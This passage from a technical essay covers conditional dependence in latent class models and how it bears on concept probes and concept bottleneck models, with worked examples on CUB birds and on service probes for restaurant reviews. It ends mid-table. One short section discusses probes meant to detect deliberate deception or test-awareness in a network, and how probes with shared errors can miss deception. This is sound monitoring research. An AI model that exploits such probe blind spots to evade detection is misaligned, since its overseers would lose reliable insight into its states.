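Vacek showed in 1985 that ignoring dependence biases the estimates of both accuracy and prevalence. In *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) measured the bias in a much larger simulation. They used four tests and made the first two dependent among ill people, with a correlation of 0.5 or 0.9. They tried 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and correlation, with 1,000 data sets for each.

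A model that assumed independence overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and in some data sets by about 40. Its 95% intervals contained the true sensitivity only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, this fell to about 5%, because a larger sample narrows the intervals without moving them closer to the true value.

*Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) simulated dependence that arises because another patient characteristic affects both tests, and found that the bias was generally small even when the effect was moderate. This is compatible with the earlier result, because a moderate effect produces only a weak correlation. If half of all cases are severe, and both tests detect 90% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones, the correlation between their misses is only 0.06. In the three-test example,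 this would raise the estimated sensitivity of A and B from 80% to 82%. Correlations of 0.5 or more require a stronger source of dependence, such as two tests that detect nearly the same thing.

### Finding the dependent pair

In 1996 Qu, Tan and Kutner proposed both a model for dependent tests and a way to find them. Their model adds a random effect, u, which is a normally distributed number for each person. In the version that Koukounari and colleagues use, the chance of a positive result is

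P(Tᵢ = 1 | disease status, u) = Φ(βᵢ + σu),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and β and σ can differ between ill and healthy people. Among ill people, u could represent how severe the disease is. If σ is zero, the tests are independent again.

Qu and colleagues suggested looking for dependent pairs by fitting the independence model and plotting each pair's residual correlation (the observed correlation minus the one the model predicts). But in Okkaoglu and colleagues' simulations, this plot flagged the dependent pair only 12.1% of the time, while it flagged the third and fourth tests, whose errors were independent, 64.9% of the time.

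For example, in one of their settings, all four tests have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and half the people are ill. If all the errors were independent, every pair of tests would agree on 82% of people. Dependence between the first two tests raises their agreement to 87%. The model almost matches this, at 86%, by overestimating the sensitivity of those two tests. But it then predicts that the third and fourth tests agree on only 79% of people. They actually agree on 82%, so they look like the dependent pair.

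The plot worked perfectly in a setting where the third and fourth tests were much more accurate than the dependent pair, but its warning was least useful there because the model's estimates were already unbiased. Q3 could mislead in a similar way for a small set of probes if two probes with a shared error dominate the latent variable the analyst infers from the scores.

The *bivariate residual*, which is Chen and Thissen's X² with latent classes in place of ability, has the same weakness. Analysts could also calculate it for latent classes fitted to image concepts, but Okkaoglu and colleagues found that the pairwise X² flagged the right pair of tests 10.3% of the time and a wrong pair, the third and fourth tests, 49.5% of the time.

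Oberski and Vermunt's main objection to such statistics is that they measure significance and not size. Their alternative, the *expected parameter change* (EPC), estimates how strong a pair's dependence would be if the model allowed it, without refitting the model. Let r be the number of people who test positive on both tests minus the number the model predicts, and let V be the variance of r after allowing for the model's other estimates. Then

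EPC = r / V, and the matching test statistic is r² / V.

The EPC is on the scale of a log odds ratio. If r is 20 and V is 40, the EPC is 0.5 and the test statistic is 10. With ten times as many people, both r and V are ten times larger, so the EPC stays at 0.5 while the test statistic rises to 100.

Dividing by V also helps when the model's other estimates have absorbed most of a pair's dependence. Then r is small, but V is small too, so the EPC can still be large. With three tests, the other estimates absorb all of the dependence, so r and V are both zero and the EPC is undefined.

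Oberski and Vermunt tested two versions on simulated data with two classes, five tests and one dependent pair. The standard version assumes the independence model is correct when calculating V, and the robust version doesn't make that assumption. The table shows what each would estimate with unlimited data. The simulation used a different scale, on which 0.5 is an odds ratio of about 7.4.

| True dependence | Standard, weaker tests | Standard, stronger tests | Robust, weaker tests | Robust, stronger tests |
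|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | −0.37 | −0.33 | −0.40 | −0.44 |
| −0.20 | −0.17 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.21 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 2.19 | 1.43 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

Both versions of the EPC are accurate for weak dependence. For strong positive dependence, the standard version can be more than four times too large, while the robust version is off by less than 40%. Small samples lower the estimates. With 128 people and a true value of 0.5, the robust version's median estimate was 0.31 for the weaker tests and 0.21 for the stronger ones. The simulation results include the EPC only for the pair that was dependent, so they don't show how often another pair would have a larger one.

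This seems to have happened when Oberski and Vermunt analyzed five dentists' judgements of whether 3,869 X-rays showed early tooth decay. Under the independence model, dentists 1 and 4 looked clearly dependent (test statistic 13.1), while dentists 1 and 5 did not (2.7). Once the model allowed dependence for five pairs, including dentists 1 and 4, the dependence between those two was no longer distinguishable from zero. Dentists 1 and 5 now had the largest remaining dependence, and the final model included their link instead. Analysts therefore need to refit the model and recalculate the EPCs after each change.

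### Different models that fit equally well

An analyst who knows that the tests are dependent still has to choose how to model the dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong model can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, measures of fit may not reveal which model is wrong. One alternative to a random effect is a finite mixture model, in which every test always classifies some people correctly and can make errors only on the rest. Koukounari and colleagues, summarizing this research, report that the two models give substantially different estimates of accuracy but are typically very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests.

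Two models of the dentists' data both pass a test of fit at the 5% level but give different estimates of dentist 4's sensitivity, the share of decayed teeth the dentist detects. Qu and colleagues' random-effects model (p = 0.38) puts it at 68%, while Oberski and Vermunt's model with five dependent pairs (p = 0.07) puts it at 57%. Oberski and Vermunt prefer their own model because it fits nearly as well with fewer parameters. That is a sensible reason to choose a model, but it is weak evidence that the sensitivity is 57% rather than 68%.

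Another of their examples uses a US Census Bureau survey that asked 9,485 people four questions about Hispanic ethnicity, two in each of two interviews. One model has a separate latent variable for each interview, while the other has a single latent variable and lets answers from the same interview depend on each other. Both models predict exactly the same frequency for every pattern of answers, but the estimated share of Hispanic people who answer "no" to the second interview's question about origin is 7.5% in the first model and 30% in the second. Which model to use depends on whether the researcher wants to measure ethnicity itself or the state that a person's answers reflect on one occasion.

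Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated data based on real studies and found that including the correct pairs of dependent tests in the model substantially reduced the bias. But in data modelled on a childhood tuberculosis study, with 2,000 children, even the correct model overestimated one test's sensitivity by an average of 7 percentage points. They also tried including every pair and shrinking weak dependences towards zero. This worked reasonably well when only ill people's results were dependent. When healthy people's results were also dependent, the calculation failed to converge in 22% of data sets, and the bias was larger than with the correct pairs.

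Reliable diagnoses for a small number of people may help more than a better model. In follow-up work summarized by the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd found that if even a small percentage of people have a gold-standard result, the accuracy estimates barely change with the assumed form of dependence.

### Probes without trustworthy labels

Many concept probes don't have this problem, because people can label the concept by reading the text, as when they mark a review as negative. It is harder to check probes for states that people can't identify from the text, such as whether a reply is deliberately deceptive or whether the network represents its situation as a test. Researchers know which instructions the prompt contained, but those instructions don't guarantee that the network is in the intended state.

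Probes can agree because they make the same errors, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are accurate. For example, several deception probes trained on the same examples of instructed lying might all miss a kind of deception that those examples lack. A latent class model that assumed independence would count their shared misses as correct negatives, and a probe trained on different data could look inaccurate because it detected what the others missed.

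Albert and Dodd's result suggests that researchers should look for a few cases where they can establish the state in some other way, including inputs that every probe scores as negative. In the example with 1,000 ill people, both tests missed the same 120, and checking only people with a positive result would have found none of them.

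## Bird attributes: concepts that depend on one another

A concept bottleneck model is a neural network that first predicts named attributes of an image, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then uses only those predictions to determine what the image shows. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and to identify bird species. The bird photographs come from the CUB dataset, which has 11,788 images of 200 species. The bird models predict 112 yes-or-no attributes for each image.

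An attribute's score in a bottleneck model is usually a linear function of an activation, so it has the same form as a probe, s = w·h + b. Unlike fitting a probe, training a bottleneck model also changes the activation to make the attributes easier to predict. In Koh and colleagues' tests, bottleneck models trained on the attributes before the species got 3.4% of attributes wrong, against 9.3% for linear probes on an ordinary species classifier. Users can also correct a bottleneck model's mistakes. For example, if it misses a bird's black wings, the user can set that attribute to "yes" and have the model predict the species again.

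### Independent given the image, or given a class

The standard model turns each score into a probability and multiplies the probabilities together:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | image) = P(c₁ | image) × … × P(cₙ | image).

The standard model treats the attribute labels as independent given the image. The labels are unknown to the model, whereas its scores are constants for a fixed image, so the assumption concerns the labels. Suppose a photograph is so dark that the model gives a black crown and a black throat a 50% chance each. It then gives each of the four combinations a 25% chance, even if birds nearly always have both or neither. If a user confirms the black crown, the model still gives the black throat a 50% chance.

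A latent class model makes the weaker assumption that the attributes are independent given both the image and an unobserved class, such as "all-black bird". When the class is uncertain, the attributes can depend on each other, so confirming one can change the probabilities of the rest.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, builds this assumption into the network. For an image x, the model predicts the probability πₖ(x) of each of K classes. It also computes one score μⱼ(x) for each attribute j. Within class k, the chance that the attribute is present is

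pₖⱼ(x) = σ(μⱼ(x) + bₖⱼ), where σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)).

The bias bₖⱼ is the same for every image. An "all-black" class would have a large positive bias for black wings and a large negative one for a white belly. The class therefore shifts the log odds of an attribute by a fixed amount, as a group does in uniform DIF. Averaging over the classes gives the probability of a whole list of attributes:

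P(c | x) = Σₖ πₖ(x) × P(c₁ | k, x) × … × P(cₙ | k, x).

When a user corrects some attributes, the model multiplies each class's weight by the probability of those corrections in that class, then rescales the weights to add up to 1:

new πₖ = πₖLₖ / Σₗ πₗLₗ.

Here Lₖ is the product of pₖⱼ for each attribute the user marks as present and 1 − pₖⱼ for each one marked absent. The probabilities within each class don't change. The update is exact because it applies Bayes' rule.

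Park illustrates this with earrings and necklaces. Three of four people with earrings also wear a necklace, compared with one of four people without earrings. Among people who are dressed up, three of four wear a necklace whether or not they have earrings. These figures are all correct for the following 24 people:

| | Both | Only earrings | Only necklace | Neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
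| Dressed up | 9 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| Not dressed up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Suppose the model can't determine a person's class from a photograph. The weights are then 2/3 for the dressed-up class and 1/3 for the other, and the chance of a necklace is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. If the user confirms earrings, all the weight moves to the dressed-up class and the chance of a necklace rises to 3/4. If the user says there are no earrings, the dressed-up class has weight 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 and the other has 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives 1/3 and 2/3, so the chance of a necklace falls to 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

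Two earlier designs also let attributes depend on each other. The autoregressive model, which Havasi and colleagues proposed in 2022, predicts attributes in a fixed order and bases each prediction on the earlier ones. Correcting an attribute directly updates only later attributes, and updating earlier ones requires random sampling.

The stochastic model, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed in 2024, draws all the scores from a multivariate normal distribution. Its "global" version uses one covariance matrix for all images, while its "amortized" version predicts a new matrix for each image. Updating the other scores exactly after a correction would require an integral with no closed form, so the model uses a single plausible score for each corrected attribute and updates the others from those scores.

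### Results on the bird photographs

Park compared these models on CUB using joint negative log-likelihood, which is −ln of the probability that a model gives to the correct list of all 112 attributes, averaged over the test images. Lower is better. The "hard" model is a standard model that passes only yes-or-no attributes to the species classifier. The last column shows the average species accuracy as a simulated user corrects the attributes one by one, starting with the one whose probability is closest to 50%.

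| Model | Attributes correct | Species correct | Joint negative log-likelihood | Average accuracy during corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, independent attributes | 95.15% | 67.3% | 16.63 | 96.0% |
| Stochastic, global | 95.15% | 67.7% | 12.96 | 97.6% |
| Stochastic, amortized | 95.44% | 69.9% | 9.17 | 98.0% |
| Latent class | 96.07% | 72.4% | 1.21 | 99.3% |

The models differ little in accuracy on single attributes. The hard model gets about 5.4 of the 112 wrong per image, and the latent class model about 4.4. But the models assign very different probabilities to the complete correct list of attributes. The typical (geometric mean) probability is about 1 in 17 million for the hard model, 1 in 9,600 for the amortized model and 30% for the latent class model.

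The latent class model also makes better use of corrections. After five corrections, it identifies 96.9% of the birds, compared with 87.5% for the stochastic model and 76.8% for the hard model. But when Park made 20% of the corrections wrong and the models treated them all as correct, the latent class model's average accuracy fell to 82.3%, slightly below the hard model's 83.0%. Giving the latent class model the users' error rate raised its average to 93.7%, because it could then give less weight to an answer that didn't fit the others.

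### What the good fit proves

These results show that modeling dependence between attributes is useful, but not that the attributes are locally independent given some meaningful class. Park notes that with enough classes the model can represent any joint distribution of yes-or-no attributes. Suppes and Zanotti's construction is uninformative for the same reason.

Park chose the number of classes from 10, 50 and 200 according to accuracy on validation images. A CUB model that the paper examines in detail has a class numbered 196, so it must have used 200 classes, which is also the number of species.

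This matters because Koh and colleagues labeled the attributes by majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got it. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) explains that the original labels are very noisy and that voting improves performance. Park uses the same processed labels.

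Voting gives every photograph of a species the same 112 labels, which makes the attributes depend on one another across the dataset. It also means that local independence given the species holds automatically. A model with 200 classes could store one list of attributes per species.

This makes the likelihoods less impressive. A model that ignores the photograph and gives each species' list a probability of 1 in 200 has a joint negative log-likelihood of ln 200 = 5.3, which is lower (better) than that of both stochastic models and the hard model. The latent class model improves on this with 1.21, but that probably reflects mainly how well the network recognizes a species or a group of similar species.

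The learned classes don't match the species perfectly. Brewer's Blackbirds make up 56% of class 196, which also includes Rusty Blackbirds, Groove-billed Anis and an American Crow. Park interprets such classes as groups of birds that look alike, which is plausible. But training starts by grouping images by their attribute labels alone, and those labels are identical within each species, so we should expect the classes to be related to species.

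CLIP, an image-text model, labelled the concepts in two other image collections, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and no vote made the labels identical within a category. On these collections, the latent class model's joint negative log-likelihood is about 30% lower than the hard model's, compared with 93% lower on CUB. We would expect a larger gain on CUB if much of it came from the voting, though other differences between the collections may contribute.

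Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that the species labels match the labels for individual photographs in only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. The labels can differ because the relevant part of the bird is hidden, because males and females look different, or because the single annotator who labelled the photograph made a mistake. An attribute accuracy of 96% therefore means that a model is good at predicting what is typical of the species. The user study in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) had to leave out photographs in which the relevant body parts weren't clearly visible, because participants couldn't have checked the attributes.

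Species labels also affect which part of the image a network uses. Saralajew and colleagues trained a model that computes each attribute score from one small patch of the image, so they could see which patch it used. With species labels, the patch was in the right place for 80% of the head attributes they tested but only 18% of the body attributes. The model was often using the head to predict the colour of the wings or tail, because the head identifies the species. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes. If many attribute scores depend on the same patch of the head, anything unusual about that patch could affect all of them.

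A meaningful test of local independence would need the original labels for individual photographs. In a species whose males and females differ, wing colour and crown colour may vary together, so species alone wouldn't explain the dependence. An analyst could fit a model with fewer classes than species and use the expected parameter change to look for pairs of attributes that remain dependent. Park reports no such check. Even if the labels passed one, the scores could still be contaminated, because the latent class model describes the distribution of the labels, not the errors in the scores.

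### Leakage between concepts

Researchers who study bottleneck models call this kind of contamination leakage. *Task leakage* means that a concept's score contains extra information about the final answer, here the species. *Interconcept leakage* means that it contains extra information about another concept. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines interconcept leakage as

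I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ),

where Cᵢ and Cⱼ are the true concepts and Ĉᵢ is the score for the first one. The mutual information I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and it is zero if they are independent. So a wing score leaks if it tells us more about the belly than the true wing colour does.

Leakage implies that the score depends on the other concept even when its own concept is fixed. To see why, write the information that Ĉᵢ and Cᵢ together give about Cⱼ in two ways:

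I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) + I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ | Cᵢ) = I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) + I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ | Ĉᵢ).

Rearranging gives

I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) = I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ | Cᵢ) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ | Ĉᵢ).

Suppose the wing score is independent of belly colour among birds with the same wing colour. The first term on the right is then zero. The second term can't be negative, so the left side can't be positive and there is no leakage. This follows the data processing inequality, by which a score that depends on the belly only through the wings can't contain more information about the belly than the wings do. Leakage therefore always violates independence given the true concept. That independence is the condition for an item to have no DIF, with belly colour as the group.

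The converse is false. Here are 1,000 hypothetical birds and a yes-or-no detector for black wings:

| Wings | Belly | Birds | Detector says "black wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | 450 | 405 (90%) |
| Black | Not black | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Not black | Black | 50 | 25 (50%) |
| Not black | Not black | 450 | 45 (10%) |

The black-wing detector is clearly contaminated by belly colour. Among birds with black wings, it detects black wings in 90% of those with a black belly but only 50% of the others. However, the true wing colour matches the belly colour in 90% of the birds, while the detector's output matches the belly colour in only 86%. The output gives less information about belly colour (0.42 bits) than the true wing colour does (0.53 bits), so the contamination doesn't count as leakage under the definition.

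The detector's mistakes removed more information about the belly than the contamination added. This can happen most easily when two concepts are strongly related, because the true concept then already contains a lot of information about the other. A DIF test would detect the problem directly by comparing the 90% with the 50%.

Label errors can also cause a false alarm. Suppose a detector identifies black wings perfectly, but annotators mislabel some wings at random. The detector's output will then contain more information about the belly than the wing labels do, so the detector will seem to leak. This is a concern for CUB's original labels, because only one person labelled each photograph.

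Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to prevent leakage during training. They point out that training a score to predict its concept doesn't stop it from containing other information. Their method adds a penalty whenever the score's distribution differs from one that depends only on that concept. If the penalty reached zero, the score would contain no information about the image beyond its concept. This would rule out leakage but also remove legitimate detail, such as how black the wings are.

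### How well the leakage measures work

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a measure for each kind of leakage. Their interconcept measure differs from the definition above because it compares two scores with each other:

max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) / √(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))),

where the entropy H measures the total uncertainty in a variable. The measure can therefore also pick up noise that two scores share, even if neither responds to the other's concept. It doesn't hold any concept fixed, so like the definition it can miss contamination when the concepts themselves are strongly related.

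An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), is closer to the definition. It trains small networks to predict each true concept from every other concept's score, then compares their AUROC with the AUROC of predictions made from the true concepts. With 112 attributes, this requires 12,432 networks, and random variation in their training makes the score unstable.

To compare the measures, Parisini and colleagues trained models with different amounts of leakage on eight datasets. They then replaced every concept score with its true value and recorded how far each model's accuracy fell short of that of a classifier trained on the true concepts. A large shortfall suggests that the model had been relying on other information in the scores. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with this shortfall.

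| Measure | Correlation on CUB | Range over eight datasets | Datasets with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task leakage | 0.72 | 0.49 to 0.84 | 8 |
| Interconcept leakage | 0.67 | 0.41 to 0.86 | 5 |
| OIS | 0.44 | −0.06 to 0.82 | 3 |

Parisini and colleagues conclude that both new measures outperform OIS on every dataset. Their results support this for the task leakage measure, but the interconcept measure had a slightly lower correlation than OIS on three of the eight datasets. The comparison also doesn't test whether the interconcept measure finds contaminated pairs, because the shortfall is a single number for the whole model and depends on how the classifier uses the scores.

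In another test, Parisini and colleagues assume that hard models trained separately from the classifier have no leakage. Both new measures are close to zero for these models but OIS isn't, and the researchers count this against OIS. However, a hard detector can leak under the formal definition. If the wing detector in the example output the belly colour, it would be right about the wings 90% of the time and would give one bit of information about the belly, compared with 0.53 bits from the true wing colour. OIS may be high for hard models because it is noisy, or because some of them leak.

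In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) measure task leakage as I(Y; Ĉ | C), the information that the scores Ĉ give about the answer Y beyond what all the true concepts C give. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on both the concepts and the scores, then compare how well the two predict the answer. In simulations, the estimate usually fell as they reduced the leakage, and XGBoost gave the most reliable results. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

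This measure would be zero on CUB with the usual labels, even if every score came from the bird's head. Each species has its own list of attributes, so the true attributes already identify the species and the scores can't add any information about it.

High accuracy doesn't rule out these problems. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy, task leakage and entanglement separately in models that learn concepts from labels produced by an image-text model. Accuracy wasn't strongly correlated with the other aspects of concept quality.

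### Whether leakage is always bad

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is necessary, because a list of concepts rarely contains everything needed for the final answer. For example, an animal classifier that uses only the listed concepts may be unable to recognize reptiles if the list doesn't include scales. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra information supplies what the concepts lack and stays separate from the part of the model that changes when a user corrects a concept.

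The main experiment kept only 22 of CUB's 112 attributes. A model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, and a second model identified 73.3%. The second model had 500 additional numbers that could carry any information about the image, and its training also penalized wrong answers after all 22 attributes had been set to their true values. Correcting its attributes still improved its accuracy, and its attribute scores were about as accurate as the first model's (average AUROC of 0.937 versus 0.939).

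Espinosa Zarlenga also compared which inputs mattered most for each species. On average, the two models had 4.3 of their five largest weights in common, while two versions of the model without leakage had 4.5 in common. Without the extra penalty, the overlap was 2.0.

This is good evidence that a model can use extra information and still respond well to corrections, but much weaker evidence that leakage between named concepts is harmless. The 500 additional numbers have no names, so nobody would mistake them for measurements of wing colour. The weights show how much the classifier relies on the wing score, but not whether that score comes from the wings. Similar AUROCs don't show where the score comes from either, because in Klein's simulation a probe became much more sensitive to a second concept while its AUROC barely changed.

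## Restaurant reviews: does the service score respond to the food?

That simulation is a side experiment in Klein's study. The main part tests probes on real language models, and its central example is a probe that scores restaurant reviews for service quality. A good probe would give the same score if the reviewer had disliked the food but felt the same about the waiter.

### Why accuracy can't settle the question

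Klein begins with a short proof. Let T be 1 for good service and 0 for bad service, and let N be 1 for good food and 0 for bad food. Now compare two scores, T and T + αN, where α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 they look like this:

| Service | Food | T | T + 0.5N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good | Bad | 1 | 1 |
| Bad | Good | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bad | Bad | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every review with good service above every review with bad service, so both have an AUROC of 1. But only one of them changes with the food.

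Accuracy is an even weaker check when service and food usually agree. Suppose they agree in 90% of reviews at each level of service, and the score is T + 2N, so that food counts twice as much as service. The score ranks a good-service review below a bad-service one only if the first has bad food (a score of 1) and the second has good food (a score of 2). That happens in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs, so the AUROC is still 0.99. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which expresses an AUROC as a weighted average over the combinations of nuisance values.

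There is similar evidence from image classifiers. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object, such as horses. For each object, they then trained a second probe on images that the first had wrongly flagged, labelled as if they showed the object. Although none of these images did, the second probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real objects, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine between the first and second probes' directions was 0.62. This is weaker evidence than the 74% accuracy and probably overstates the problem, because using the first probe to choose the second one's training images pulls the two directions together.

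### Four targets, each with a nuisance

Klein studied four pairs of target and nuisance in two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Nuisance edits | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Good or bad service | Good or bad food | 210 | 41% |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 1,561 | 93% |
| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Contains a negation | 1,427 | 58% |
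| Amazon reviews | Negative sentiment | Writer mentions themselves | 1,083 | 68% |

At each of seven layers, Klein averaged the activations over the tokens of a text and fitted ten probes. One used the difference between the average activations of the two target classes. Five used logistic regression, each configured differently, and four used partial least squares, which first finds a few directions that vary closely with the label. This gave 70 standard probes per setting, none of which used the nuisance labels.

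Klein trained the probes on samples of 2,000 texts in which target and nuisance agreed 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Agreement of 90% is plausible, since in the original biographies 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women.

The edits change the nuisance and leave the target unchanged. The restaurant edits come from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), for which crowd workers rewrote real reviews as if one aspect of the meal had been different. In the paper's toy example, "excellent lobster" becomes "terrible lobster" while the decor stays excellent and the waiter stays rude. Five other workers then labelled each version. In the other settings, a language model made the edits, for example by swapping the pronouns and first name in a biography, or by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails".

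Such edits can easily change more than they should, so Klein had two AI judges compare each pair of texts without knowing which was edited. A pair counted only if both judges found the target unchanged, the text as fluent as before and no other major change in meaning. Both also had to confirm that the nuisance had changed, except in the Amazon reviews, where a word list was enough. By the crowd workers' labels, this filter raised the share of correct restaurant edits from 83% to 94% but threw out half of the correct ones. The main restaurant results are therefore based on 86 pairs.

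Klein also made placebo edits, which replace neutral words with synonyms. These edits measure how far a score moves when the wording changes but the target and the nuisance stay the same.

### Comparing reviews and rewriting them

The first of Klein's two main measures compares different reviews that have the same service label:

leak = ½ × (|A₁ − 0.5| + |A₀ − 0.5|).

Here A₁ is the AUROC of the *service* score for separating good food from bad food among reviews with good service, and A₀ is the same AUROC among reviews with bad service. The leak is 0 if the service score doesn't help separate good food from bad food within either group, and its maximum is 0.5.

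This is a DIF statistic, where service corresponds to ability and food to group membership. Klein matches reviews on their true service label, which avoids the circularity of matching people on a total score from the test itself. The formula averages absolute differences, so opposite effects in the two groups can't cancel.

The second measure is the experimental counterpart of the first. It compares a review with its own edited version:

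CF_N = (average change in the score when only the nuisance changes) / (average score gap between the two target classes).

A positive value means the service score moves in the direction of the training correlation, so better food raises it. A value of 1 would mean that changing the food moves the service score as far as changing the service normally does.

CF_N and the leak can differ considerably for the same contamination. If the service score is T + 0.5N plus normally distributed noise, CF_N is 0.5 however noisy the score is. The leak is 0.42 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, but only 0.14 if the standard deviation is 1, because noise hides the difference between the food groups.

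A leak can also appear when the probe works correctly. A reviewer who loved the food may praise the waiter more warmly, and a probe that picks up degrees of praise will then score service higher in good-food reviews, even within the good-service group. Rewriting only the sentence about the food rules out this explanation, because the praise for the waiter stays the same. Rewording a test question for randomly chosen students would do the same in a DIF study.

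### How much equally accurate probes differ

The table shows the results for probes trained with 90% agreement. It includes only probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Target and nuisance | Model | Best AUROC | Equivalent probes | Range of CF_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.966 | 9 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Service, food | Gemma | 0.979 | 8 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
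| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.998 | 65 | 0.09 to 0.42 |
| Occupation, gender | Gemma | 0.998 | 61 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | 0.992 | 45 | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| Sentiment, negation | Gemma | 0.994 | 60 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.993 | 27 | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| Sentiment, first person | Gemma | 0.994 | 49 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

On Qwen, changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score between 54% and 83% of the way from one service class to the other. Choosing among the nine probes by accuracy would not have revealed this. Placebo edits moved scores by a median of 0.01 to 0.06, but the comparison is a little unfair for restaurant reviews because swapping a few synonyms changes much less text than a crowd worker's rewrite.

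The exact figures for restaurants depend on the filter. On Qwen, probes within 0.01 of the best range from 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted edits, and from 0.61 to 1.15 on all 210 human edits without the filter. The ranking of the probes hardly changes, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than any single value.

Checking that a service probe responds to service doesn't show whether it also responds to food, either. When an edit changed what a review said about the service but not the food, the score from every near-best service probe moved by 0.84 to 1.19 times the class gap. Yet some of those probes barely responded to food, while others responded to it almost as strongly as to service.

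The relationship between a probe's accuracy and its response to the nuisance concept varied by dataset. Among probes within 0.05 of the best, the rank correlation between AUROC and CF_N ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. It was clearly negative for restaurants in both models, so more accurate service probes tended to respond less to food, but it was positive for biographies. A researcher therefore can't tell whether a more accurate probe responds less to the nuisance concept without measuring that response.

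### Correlated training data

Most of the contamination came from the training data. This table gives the CF_N of a logistic probe in each setting, with the probe's layer and configuration chosen for accuracy. The last column is for a probe trained on activations with the nuisance removed.

| Target and nuisance | Model | Trained at 50% agreement | Trained at 90% | Trained at 90%, nuisance removed |
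|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service, food | Qwen | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Service, food | Gemma | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Occupation, gender | Qwen | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Occupation, gender | Gemma | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment, negation | Qwen | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, negation | Gemma | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment, first person | Qwen | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Sentiment, first person | Gemma | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

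The two Amazon settings help rule out another explanation, that probes absorb a feature because it goes with sentiment in ordinary language. Negation does go with sentiment, appearing in 64% of the negative training reviews and 30% of the positive ones. First-person wording is about equally common in both, appearing in 66% of the negative reviews and 68% of the positive ones. But when Klein chose training reviews in which first-person wording and negative sentiment agreed 90% of the time, probes absorbed first-person wording at least as much as negation.

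The negation results are less reliable than the others because replacing "not good" with "bad" can make a review harsher. Two further AI models judged that 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or had broken the text, compared with 2% to 14% of the first-person edits.

We would expect a probe to use food if food helped it to predict service. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can use a second concept even when its own concept is enough for perfect accuracy.

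Their proof concerns classifiers that put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples, which is also where logistic regression ends up if it trains for long enough on classes that a line can separate. Take four reviews, and suppose the network represents service and food by one number each:

| Review | Service | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly good service, good food | 1 | 1 |
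| Fairly bad service, bad food | −1 | −1 |
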